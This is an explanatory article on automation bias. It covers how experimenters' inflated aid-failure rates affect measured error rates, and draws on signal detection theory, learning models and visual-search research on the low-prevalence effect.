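# How the frequency of aid failures in experiments affects measured automation-bias error rates

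## Why experiments make decision aids fail more often than real ones do

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system when other available information would show that it is wrong. Psychologists named it in the 1990s after watching pilots in simulated flights. It can arise with any decision aid, which is an automated system, AI included, that detects, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Spell-checkers and car satellite navigation are examples.

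An omission error occurs when a person fails to respond to a problem that the aid did not report. For example, a writer types "form" for "from", the spell-checker leaves it unmarked because "form" is a word, and the writer sends the letter without the careful reading that would have caught the slip. A commission error occurs when a person follows wrong advice from the aid. For example, a driver hears an instruction to turn left and obeys it despite a no-entry sign in plain view. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, Skitka attributes commission errors to people following a directive without comparing it with other information, or following it even though other information contradicts it.

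Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, connect omission and commission errors using two terms from research on warnings. Reliance means taking no action because the aid has raised no alert, and compliance means acting because it has raised one. Too much reliance produces omission errors, and too much compliance produces commission errors. The same person can easily have too much of one and too little of the other, for instance by trusting a smoke alarm's silence completely but ignoring the alarm whenever it sounds.

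Good aids seldom fail, so automation-bias errors are hard to observe. Experimenters make the aid fail often to produce more of them, so the published error rates come from people who encountered frequent failures. Whether those rates hold for people who almost never encounter a failure depends first on which error rate is being considered.

### Conditional and joint error rates

The conditional error rate is the probability that a person errs when the aid has failed. Experimenters estimate it by dividing the number of aid failures in which people erred by the total number of aid failures they encountered. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, an experiment on spotting undersea threats with automatic cues, measures misuse this way, dividing the number of wrong cues a person accepted by the number of wrong cues that person saw.

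The joint error rate is the probability, per case, that the aid fails and the person errs as well. It is the product of two quantities:

joint error rate = failure prevalence × conditional error rate

Failure prevalence is the share of cases in which the aid fails. If an aid fails once in 1,000 cases and its user makes an error in 40% of those failures, the joint error rate is 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or four cases in 10,000.

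A risk analysis takes the conditional rate from the experiment. Engineers who estimate the safety of a plant or an aircraft use "human error probabilities", and O'Reilly's *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)* defines such a probability as the chance that an error will occur when a person performs a given task. For automation bias, the task is coping with an aid that has just failed. A widely used method, the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP), combines these probabilities along a sequence of actions. Hanover College's *Calculation of Human Error Probability* explains that each probability is conditional on the action before it. To get the joint rate, the analyst multiplies the conditional rate by the failure prevalence from engineering tests or service records. Analysts should not take the joint rate directly from the experiment, because the experimenter chose how often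 the aid failed. An aid made to fail in 10% of cases will yield a joint rate a hundred times that of an aid that fails in 0.1%, even if people respond to each failure in the same way.

Multiplying the aid's failure rate by the person's error rate over all cases gives the correct rate of joint failure only if the two fail independently. Often they don't, because the same cases are hard for both. A faint tumour on an X-ray, for example, is hard for both the software and the radiologist to detect. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi built their model of computer-assisted cancer detection around this correlation, which most methods of assessing human reliability had overlooked. If an experimenter makes the aid fail on easy cases, people will catch a larger share of the failures than they would in real use, where failures cluster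 on hard cases. The person's error rate when the aid fails therefore depends on which cases it fails on, even if the number of failures stays the same.

Predicting how many cancers will be missed next year requires the joint rate, but deciding whether a human reviewer is worth having as a safeguard requires the conditional rate. This is because one minus the conditional rate is the share of the aid's failures that the reviewer catches.

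### Why experimenters seed failures

A laboratory needs 10,000 cases on average to observe how people respond to just 10 failures of an aid that fails once in 1,000 cases. At 20 seconds a case, that takes about 56 hours of continuous work.

Ten failures are also too few for a precise estimate. If people go wrong in four of the ten, the estimated error rate when the aid fails is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Narrowing it to about ten percentage points either side takes about 92 failures, which means 92,000 cases and over 500 hours, even on the generous assumption that every response is independent of the others. With an aid that fails in 10% of cases, 92 failures take 920 cases, or about five hours.

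Spreading the work over many people is of limited help. Fifty-six participants could each do one hour, but each would see only 180 cases, and about five in six participants would never see the aid fail. The laboratory would be paying for most sessions without learning how people respond to a failure.

Experimenters deliberately place aid failures in the sequence of cases, which is called seeding. They therefore know exactly which cases the aid got wrong. With a real aid and real cases, this may take months to establish or never become clear.

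In Skitka's first study, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the instruments were always right. Across the eight flights there were 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them, creating six opportunities for an omission error, and gave a directive that contradicted the gauges or the map for another six, creating six opportunities for a commission error. On average, an event came every 40 seconds and an aid failure about every five and a half minutes. If the aid had missed one event in 1,000, each student would have had to fly for about 67 hours to encounter the same six omission opportunities.

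High failure rates are still normal in experiments with current AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, induced errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams that an AI system generated for their 577 participants. The choice of cases can also raise the failure rate, even when researchers induce no errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people's accuracy when the AI was right with their accuracy when it was wrong, on 122 test items that had gone to humans because the AI's confidence was low. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, or 62%. That rate is somewhat realistic for a workplace that sends people only the doubtful cases, but it is little guide to one where people review everything.

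Some highly reliable systems fail only once in 10 million hours of use, a history that no laboratory can reproduce. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of these systems tend to underestimate the possibility of a failure and to trust the system too much.

### One aid, two failure prevalences

Target prevalence is the share of cases that contain the thing searched for, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan, whatever the aid reports. Target prevalence, failure prevalence and the aid's overall reliability (the share of cases it gets right) are easy to confuse with one another.

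For example, an aid might screen 1,000 cases, 10 of which contain a target. Its sensitivity, the share of targets it detects, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of target-free cases on which it correctly raises no alert, is also 90%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No target | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, so its overall reliability is 90%. Of its 100 failures, 99 are false alarms and one is a miss, so the failure prevalence is 9.9% for false alarms and 0.1% for misses. A user of this aid has 99 opportunities for a commission error for every opportunity for an omission error. About 92% of the alerts are wrong, while the absence of an alert is wrong about once in 900 times.

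With target prevalence *p*, misses make up *p* × (1 − sensitivity) of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). If a laboratory uses the same aid with targets in half of the 1,000 cases, which is a convenient way to collect data on both kinds of case, the aid misses 50 targets and raises 50 false alarms. Its sensitivity, specificity and overall reliability are unchanged, but misses are 50 times as common as before and false alarms only about half as common. The description "a 90% reliable aid" fits both situations, so a reader can infer almost nothing from it about what the aid's users have learned to expect.

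Designers widen the gap between the two prevalences deliberately. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the fail-safe approach behind most alarm systems. Designers set the threshold very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible, and as a result most alarms are false. Operators who get repeated false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf phenomenon. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots watched for conflicting air traffic while doing a tracking task, and they complied with alerts less as false alerts became more common. That experiment used four false alarms to each miss, compared with 99 to one in the 1,000-case example.

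This is why failure prevalence needs to be stated separately for each type of failure. A user of the aid in the table has good reason to doubt its alerts but little reason to suspect a problem when it gives no alert. If that user adapts to experience, the same aid should make commission errors less likely after a false alarm and omission errors more likely after a miss.

### Why the conditional rate may not carry over

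The usual calculation treats the conditional error rate as a property of people, which can be measured once in a laboratory and then applied anywhere. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates AI-assisted checks on payments in the main US food-assistance programme, makes a similar assumption. The simulation first varied the share of detectable errors that the AI flags from 60% to 100%, while keeping the chance that a reviewer corrects a real flagged error at 80%. It then varied the reviewers' success rate over the same range and kept the AI's detection rate at 80%. The reviewers' rate applies to correct flags rather than aid failures, but the simulation still assumes that it doesn't depend on how well the AI detects errors.

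That assumption is wrong if people adapt to how often the aid fails. Suppose developers reduce an aid's failure rate from 1% of cases to 0.1%. If the conditional rate stays at 20%, joint errors fall from 20 in 10,000 cases to two. But if users check less as failures become rarer, and the conditional rate rises to 60%, joint errors fall only to six in 10,000. The improvement is still worth having, but it reduces joint errors by a factor of a little over three instead of ten, and the human reviewer now catches two in five of the aid's failures instead of four in five.

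Assuming a constant conditional error rate can underestimate the joint rate in the field only by a limited factor, because no conditional rate can exceed 100%. If the laboratory rate was 40%, as it roughly was for omission errors in Skitka's first study, the true joint rate in the field can be at most two and a half times the estimate. If the laboratory rate was 5%, the true joint rate can be up to twenty times the estimate, so reassuringly low laboratory rates allow the largest proportional underestimates.

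Whether and how much people adapt to an aid's failure rate has to be tested. One reason to suspect that they do is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Another comes from older research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. That research grew out of the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that marked German submarines. Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with a simulated display, and his observers' accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour.

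In the 1980s the human-factors researcher Robert Mackie criticised vigilance research for using unrealistically high signal rates. Published figures support his criticism. Grier (2003) puts the usual laboratory rate at 2% to 5% of events and notes that real rates may be lower. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of the field, reproduces three classic curves of declining performance from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. It also describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed observers a row of disks every two seconds. One disk was slightly larger in 2% to 36% of the rows, depending on the condition. Even the lowest rate meant 36 targets an hour. Within that range, as targets became more common, observers reported more of the real targets and more targets that were not there.

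Mackie's complaint was about how often targets appeared, and most of the observers in those experiments had no aid. It also applies to automation, because a person supervising an aid is watching for it to fail. An experimenter who makes the aid fail every few minutes raises the signal rate, just as the vigilance laboratories did.

Lowering the failure rate partway through a session may not solve the problem. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, several studies found that people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. Similarly, a practice block with many aid failures, which many experimenters would include simply to show participants what a failure looks like, could keep people alert through a test in which failures are rare.

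## Theory: how expected failure frequency changes checking and overriding

People who expect an aid to fail only rarely may miss a larger share of its failures, either because they stop checking it or because they check it but require more evidence before overriding it. Both tendencies depend on expectancy, which is how likely a person thinks a failure is. People form this expectation largely from what they have seen the aid do, so a theory of rare failures also needs to explain how people learn.

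### Demanding stronger evidence

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people make decisions from noisy evidence. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before saying "yes". *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls these discriminability and response bias, and applies them to decisions ranging from reading a medical test to judging whether a defendant is guilty.

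When a person works with an aid, a "yes" response can mean "the aid is wrong". Overriding a wrong aid is then a hit, and overriding a correct one is a false alarm, or needless override. The conditional error rate is one minus the hit rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems this way, as a search for cues that something has gone wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Its false-alarm rate is therefore the conditional error rate for commission errors, calculated over the cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI.

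The standard formulas for sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*) are:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who overrides 84% of wrong answers and 16% of correct ones has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. Someone who overrides 50% of wrong answers and 2.3% of correct ones has the same *d′* but a *c* of 1. The two are equally good at telling wrong answers from correct ones, but the second person is more reluctant to override and so misses half of the aid's failures, while the first misses only 16%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that ordinary performance measures can hide such differences. It reports that an AI recommendation changes how much evidence analysts consider sufficient, while "hypothesis-driven"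 systems, which present evidence for and against possible answers, leave that threshold about where it is without AI.

The best criterion depends on how often the aid fails. Let *p* be the probability that the aid is wrong before the person has looked at the evidence. Accepting the aid's answer risks a loss if the aid is wrong, and overriding it risks a loss if the aid is right. Overriding is the better choice when

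*p* × (likelihood of this evidence if the aid is wrong) × (loss from accepting a wrong answer)

is greater than

(1 − *p*) × (likelihood of this evidence if the aid is right) × (loss from overriding a correct answer).

Dividing both sides by the terms that don't depend on the evidence leaves a threshold for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the aid is wrong than if it is right:

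threshold = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (loss from overriding a correct answer)/(loss from accepting a wrong one)

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the general form of this rule, in which the optimal *c* is the natural logarithm of the threshold, divided by *d′*. The table applies it to a person whose *d′* is 2 and whose two losses are equal.

| Failure prevalence | Likelihood-ratio threshold | Optimal *c* | Conditional error rate | Needless overrides (share of correct answers) |
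|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3.45 | 99% | under 0.001% |

The person's ability is the same in every row. When the aid fails in 1% of cases, someone who minimizes total mistakes will still accept nine in ten of its wrong answers, because acting on evidence of this quality would mean overriding far more correct answers than wrong ones.

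The effect is smaller when the evidence is clearer. With a *d′* of 4, the optimal conditional error rate at 1% prevalence is about 20%. Criterion shift should therefore matter most for ambiguous failures, such as a faint shadow on a scan, and least for obvious ones, such as a no-entry sign in plain view.

The relevant *p* also depends on whether the aid has just given an alert. In the earlier example of an aid that screens 1,000 cases, 99 of the 108 alerts were wrong, so with equal losses the threshold for dismissing an alert is about 0.09. Of the 892 cases without an alert, one was a miss, so the threshold for acting without an alert is 891. A user of this aid should therefore need little evidence to dismiss an alert but very strong evidence to suspect a miss.

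### How far people shift their criterion

Experiments since the 1960s have shown that people move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. In 1981 Alice Healy and Michael Kubovy had people sort heights into men's and women's, and the participants' criteria fell between the neutral point and the optimum. The criteria were closer to the optimum when the sexes differed in frequency than when correct answers for one sex earned a larger reward.

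Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, measured both shortfalls in 319 people, who saw two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and chose the one with more. On some trials, a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. Both cues give a likelihood-ratio threshold of 3, so an ideal observer would respond to them in the same way. When the probability cue favoured the left and came before the dots, the median criterion was 0.58 and the median optimum was 0.76. For the equivalent reward cue, they were 0.19 and 0.69. Across both sides, with cues before or after the dots, the median criterion was 70% to 79% of the optimum for probabilities and 28% to 41% for rewards.

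One possible explanation is that people misjudge probabilities and the value of money, then respond sensibly to the distorted values. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, tested this by measuring each person's distortions in a separate lottery task and recalculating the optimal criterion from them. People's criteria were still not close to that optimum. How steeply a person's expected gain rose at the neutral point predicted their criterion better, which suggests that people judge how much they stand to gain by moving the criterion rather than look for the best position.

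People also find it hard to disregard weak evidence. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a memory task in which participants had almost nothing to remember and one kind of error had serious consequences. Participants could have avoided that error by following a simple rule, but they still made it at least 25% of the time on average, even when they received admonishing feedback after each trial.

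When an aid rarely fails, conservatism about probabilities will lead people to override it more often than the table recommends, so they will catch more failures but also reject more correct answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found this pattern in an online fact-checking experiment, where participants judged statements as true or false after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI was confident, and so unlikely to be wrong, participants were less accurate than if they had followed it, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They gave the AI's predictions about the right weight.

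Conservatism may do harm when failures are both rare and serious. If accepting a wrong answer is 100 times as harmful as overriding a correct one, and the aid fails in 1% of cases, the adjustments for probability and stakes nearly cancel. The optimal threshold is 0.99, and a person with a *d′* of 2 who uses it would miss about 16% of failures. If people instead make three quarters of the adjustment for probability and only a third of the adjustment for stakes, roughly as participants did with the dots, and the two adjustments add, they would miss about 48%. This extrapolates from odds of three to one to odds of about a hundred to one, so the 48% is only illustrative. But the miss rate would exceed 16% under any combination in which people respond more fully to rarity than to stakes.

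### Checking less often

A criterion only matters if there is evidence to apply it to. Many aids put the evidence a click away, on another screen or in a long document, and a person who never opens it will accept every wrong answer, however sensitive they would have been. If an unchecked failure always leads to an error, and a person who detects a failure always corrects it, then:

conditional error rate = 1 − P(check) × P(detect, given a check)

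Someone who checks half of the cases and detects 90% of the failures in them has a conditional error rate of 55%.

Checking has a cost in time and effort, and its benefit depends on the chance that there is something to find. It is worth doing only if

*p* × P(detect, given a check) × loss from an uncaught failure > cost of a check

With a detection probability of 0.9, a loss of 100 per uncaught failure and a cost of 1 per check, the break-even failure prevalence is 1/(0.9 × 100), or about 1.1%. A person who follows this rule exactly will check every case when the aid fails 2% of the time and no cases when it fails 1% of the time. As prevalence falls from 2% to 1%, the conditional error rate therefore rises from 10% to 100%. The joint error rate also rises, from two to ten in 1,000 cases, even though the aid fails half as often. The total cost per 1,000 cases still falls, from 1,200 (1,000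 in checks and 200 in uncaught failures) to 1,000 (all in uncaught failures).

A real workforce is unlikely to show such a sharp jump. Some cases are quicker to check than others, people differ in how much they mind the effort, and few would know the failure prevalence to within a percentage point. The average checking rate should therefore change gradually with prevalence, and fastest somewhere around the break-even point. People can also check less thoroughly instead of less often, as when searchers give up sooner because targets are rare, and that too lowers the probability of detection.

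It is debatable whether someone who stops checking below the break-even point is biased. Their behaviour fits the definition of automation bias, but so does trusting a pocket calculator. If they know how often the aid fails and personally bear all the consequences of checking or not checking, skipping the check is the better policy, because the time saved outweighs the occasional error.

Those conditions often don't hold. A radiologist spends the time on a second look, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed tumour. If the person checking bears only a tenth of the loss, the break-even prevalence in the example rises from 1.1% to 11%, and between those values they skip checks that would be worthwhile overall. The person may also have the failure prevalence wrong, or an employer may have hired them to check every case whatever the odds. The conditional error rate is the same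 in all of these situations, so a risk analyst doesn't need the label, but the remedies differ. Better information helps someone who underestimates the failure rate, but someone who has judged the odds correctly will check more only if checking takes less time or effort or they have a larger personal stake.

Where checking takes almost no time or effort, people should keep doing it however reliable the aid is. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton came close to this situation in a 2014 experiment with 60 students, *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*. Participants earned three minerals a second by keeping a mouse pointer inside a moving box, and 100 more for each full cart they dispatched from a second, hidden window. An aid sounded a tone when it classified a cart as full. Its four versions had equal sensitivity but missed between 9% and 33% of full carts. The number of times participants opened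 the second window without a tone did not differ significantly between versions.

The experimenters thought this was because looking carried no tangible penalty. A two-second look would have meant losing about six minerals, compared with a gain of 100 for finding a full cart. With 15 people in each group and wide variation between them, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference. The experimenters also didn't explicitly tell participants about the aid's misses, so participants could discover them only by looking.

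Checks this easy are common in laboratories. An experiment that makes checking easier than it is at work will place the break-even point too low, and may find little effect of failure prevalence for that reason alone. In the fact-checking experiment, where checking took effort, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information.

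### Learning how often the aid fails

The formulas for the criterion and for checking both contain *p*, but nobody hands most users that number. They estimate it from experience, and the simplest widely used model of how they do so is the delta rule. After each case, the learner compares what happened with what they expected and moves the estimate part of the way towards the outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

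Suppose someone starts out believing that an aid is right 80% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.1. Each case then moves their estimate a tenth of the way toward 1 if the aid was right, or toward 0 if it was wrong. A correct answer raises the estimate from 0.80 to 0.82, and a second raises it to 0.838. If the aid then fails, the estimate drops to about 0.754. The one failure more than undoes the two successes because it was further from what the person expected. Older cases count for less as new ones come in.

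Strickland and colleagues (2024) compared the delta rule with other models using the judgements of 240 students, who each classified 120 or 160 ships with the help of an automated aid. For each ship, the student made a classification, saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the correct answer. The student then estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The aid's reliability ranged from 30% to 95% across eight conditions and in most cases changed without warning during the task.

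A single delta rule could not reproduce both the strong effect of the latest case and the slower influence of the aid's long-run record. The best model overall, which came first in seven of the eight conditions, was a "two-kernel" delta rule. It runs a slow learner and a fast learner together from the same starting estimate. In this model, the person reports the slow learner's estimate while the two roughly agree. If the estimates differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed, the person reports the fast learner's estimate.

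Four of the eight conditions began with 90% reliability. In the condition where reliability later settled at 75%, the average starting estimate was 0.78, the slow and fast learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold for switching between the two estimates was 0.31. After 70 correct answers in a row, the slow estimate is about 0.97 and the fast one almost 1. One failure then lowers the fast estimate to 0.65, but the gap between the two is still just under the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate, now 0.94. A second failure straight afterwards triggers the switch, and the reported estimate falls to 0.42. After one more correct answer, it returns to 0.92. The fitted values varied between conditions, and in some of them a single failure would have been enough to trigger the switch.

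If someone has seen no failures, the delta rule keeps lowering their expected failure rate by the same proportion after every success. Starting from 22%, with a learning rate of 0.03, the expected rate falls to about 1% after 100 correct answers and 0.05% after 200. It drops below the 1.1% break-even point for checking after about 100 cases, or a little over half an hour at 20 seconds a case. A statistician who began with no opinion about the aid would also estimate a failure rate of about 1% after 100 successes, but 0.5% after 200, because 200 successes are not enough to rule out an aid that fails once in a few hundred cases. The delta-rule learner therefore becomes overconfident, and increasingly so with each further success.

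No one in these experiments saw 200 cases in a row without an aid failure, so this extends the model well beyond its data. The students' estimates also tended to lag behind the aid's true reliability, and some students barely learned. Among those whose judgements clearly favoured one model, the share best described by a model with no learning reached 47% in the condition where reliability fell from 90% to 70% for 40 ships and then recovered. Some of these students may not have been trying. Even so, if temporarily tripling the failure rate had so little effect on their estimates, people could take a long time to notice a fall from 1% to 0.1%.

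Unlike many users, the students learned the correct answer every time. At work, an uncaught failure usually looks like a success. If an aid fails in 1% of cases and its user misses 60% of the failures, it appears to the user to fail in only 0.4% of cases. That impression discourages checking, so the user notices even fewer failures, until they learn of one through its consequences.

Recent experience may also act on the criterion directly. Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, had ten people sort tilted ellipses into two overlapping categories. The best model for the group was a running average of the examples from each category, with the most weight on the latest ones. People kept adjusting their criterion this way after long practice, even when the categories stayed the same. By analogy, someone who has not encountered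 an aid failure for months may have an outdated idea of what one looks like and a low estimate of how often failures happen.

### Stated and experienced reliability

An experimenter could try to avoid the problem by telling participants that the aid almost never fails, then seeding frequent failures. Whether this works probably depends on what participants can see. In the dot experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the cue described to participants as having three-to-one odds of being correct was correct on only 66% of trials, or about two to one. The optimal criterion for the true odds was below 0.5, so participants who had moved to 0.58 had gone slightly too far. They got no feedback after each trial and kept believing the stated odds, using the same criterion in the second half of the experiment as in the first.

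When participants get feedback, their experience with the aid should soon outweigh its stated reliability. In the delta rule, stated reliability can only set the starting estimate. After 100 cases, that estimate keeps about 5% of its weight if the learning rate is 0.03, and about 37% if it is 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.03, a participant who starts out believing that the aid fails once in 1,000 cases, and then sees it fail in 10% of them, would expect a failure rate of about 8% after 50 cases.

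People may not fully believe the stated figure, even at first. In one of the three ship experiments, students were told at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. Their average starting estimates were between 77% and 84%, compared with 58% to 78% in the experiments that gave no such information. The response slider reset to 50% before every judgement, which may have lowered the estimates.

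In studies of choices between gambles, people tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn them from experience. One reason is that a short run of experience often contains no rare outcome. If an aid fails on average once in 1,000 cases, about 61% of users will see no failure in their first 500 cases. A warning about rare failures might therefore affect new users most and lose force as they keep using the aid without seeing it fail.

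### Telling the explanations apart

Counting the failures people catch and the correct answers they override is not enough to tell whether they have raised their criterion or started checking fewer cases. Suppose someone who checks every case catches 90% of failures and needlessly overrides 10% of correct answers, which gives a *d′* of 2.56 and a *c* of 0. If they check only half of the cases but judge those the same way, they will catch 45% of failures and override 5% of correct answers, which gives a *d′* of 1.52 and a *c* of 0.89. An analyst would conclude that the person had become more cautious and less perceptive, although their judgment of the cases they check has not changed.

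The drop in *d′* does not by itself show that people skipped checks. Zheng and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell when cues shifted people's criterion in a task where the dots were always visible. They attribute the drop to random variation in where people place a shifted criterion.

Experimenters therefore need to record checking, for example by requiring a click to open the source data or by tracking eye movements. If people check as often as before but accept more wrong answers after seeing the evidence, their criterion for overriding the aid has changed. If they open the evidence less often but catch the same share of failures when they do, the added errors come from less checking. Eye tracking is less certain than recording clicks, since a person can look at a gauge without taking in the reading.

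Another test is to use blatant failures. A higher criterion should have little effect on whether people catch an error that is obvious to anyone who looks, but people who don't look will miss obvious and subtle errors alike. Making checks harder or easier should change how often people check, but not how they use evidence already on the screen. Zuniga and colleagues planned to make checking harder in their next experiments for a similar reason.

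Learning can change the criterion, checking or both, so experimenters can look for it by varying when failures occur. Two groups could meet the same number of failures, one early in the session and the other late, and then face the same final failure. If people respond to the overall failure rate, both groups should catch the final failure equally often. If they give recent cases more weight, the group with the late failures should catch it more often. Telling participants that the aid has become more reliable, without showing them new cases, would test how far they act on stated rates. Experimenters can also ask for an estimate of the aid's reliability after every case, as Strickland and colleagues did, and see whether errors follow that estimate or the programmed frequency. However, the question may remind people that the aid can fail.

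## Evidence from visual search and professional screening

Psychologists have tested the effects of rarity most thoroughly in visual search, where a person looks for a target among other objects. Most of these experiments involve no decision aid, so they apply to aid failures only by analogy. But they cover target prevalences from 50% down to about 0.1%, and some of the participants were radiologists doing their ordinary work.

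### The search for tools

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in imitation luggage X-rays crowded with overlapping objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, about 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

In the older vigilance experiments, signals disappeared, so an observer whose attention lapsed briefly lost the chance to respond. Here each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that images in screening also remain until the expert chooses to move on. The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. That fits a stricter criterion, but a shorter search could also lower false alarms, just as skipped checks do.

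Other researchers have since found the low-prevalence effect in many kinds of search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches for letters, skin lesions and even a horizontal line among vertical ones, which is a very easy task.

### Stricter criteria and shorter searches

Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed in 2010 that the rarity of targets affects two separate decisions. A searcher inspects objects one at a time and decides whether each is a target. If it isn't, the searcher decides whether to keep looking or answer "no target". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling something a target, and they give up sooner. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* illustrates both changes with a search for lions. A person in a city park would look around briefly and hesitate to call a light brown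 blur a lion, but on safari might search all day and shout at the first glimpse.

The two changes compound, much as checking and detecting do when a person supervises an aid. If a searcher reaches 97% of targets before giving up and recognizes 96% of those, the miss rate is 1 − 0.97 × 0.96, or about 7%. If the two figures fall to 85% and 82%, the miss rate rises to about 30%. These percentages are only illustrative, since many other pairs would give the same miss rates.

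Quitting a search early can't explain the low prevalence effect in every setting. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people monitoring a continuously changing display, so they had no individual image to stop searching. They attribute the effect there to a higher activation threshold; roughly, an object needs a stronger signal before the person responds to it. Supervising a plant or a vehicle is more like this monitoring task than like working through a pile of X-rays.

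People may also miss rare targets because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, examined how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and concluded that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare ones. If that is right, an hour-long laboratory session may understate the problem, since people's minds have more time to wander during a full shift.

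### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many misses were keypress errors. Someone who has answered "no target" fifty times in a row may press the same key again just as a target appears. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people search for tools among photographs of other objects, with tools in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays. Half of the participants could reverse their previous answer by pressing an extra key during the next display.

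As tools became rarer, participants without the extra key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of them, while those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Before corrections, the group with the key had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, so the two groups' initial miss rates were similar. Nearly all corrections (94%) reversed a miss.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that if the effect disappears when people can correct themselves, experimenters may safely make targets more common than they are in real life. This would make research on automation bias much easier, but their data support it only weakly. Each group had ten people, each of whom saw 20 tools in the rarest condition. The group with the extra key still missed two and a half times as large a share of tools at 2% prevalence as at 50%. That difference was not statistically significant, but ten people could easily be too few to detect it.

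Peltier and Becker (2017) report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that neither their earlier work nor another team's reproduced the result, and that Mitroff himself later published evidence of a low-prevalence effect.

Wolfe's group tested whether haste alone explained the misses by issuing "speeding tickets" to volunteers who answered too quickly, but the volunteers still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people might have avoided tickets by waiting before they began to search, which would slow their answers without giving them more time to look.

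Slips probably account for some misses in fast, repetitive tasks. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display on average. According to the same paper, radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, which leaves much less room for a reflexive answer.

### Road hazards

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers third-of-a-second clips of dashboard-camera video and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as sudden braking or a pedestrian in the road. Sixteen people took part in two sessions, one with hazards in 50% of the clips and one with hazards in 4%. They missed 18.2% of hazards in the 50% session and 39.7% in the 4% session, while false alarms fell from 8.6% of safe clips to 1.4%. Their criterion *c* rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and their *d′* did not change significantly.

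Participants saw their percentage of correct answers every 60 clips, so they had some reason to maximize their accuracy. Given their sensitivity, the best criterion for doing so at 4% prevalence would be about 1.26, which would miss about half of the hazards. Their criterion shifted only about 60% as far as the ideal one, so they missed fewer hazards than the ideal criterion would have, which is another case of conservatism.

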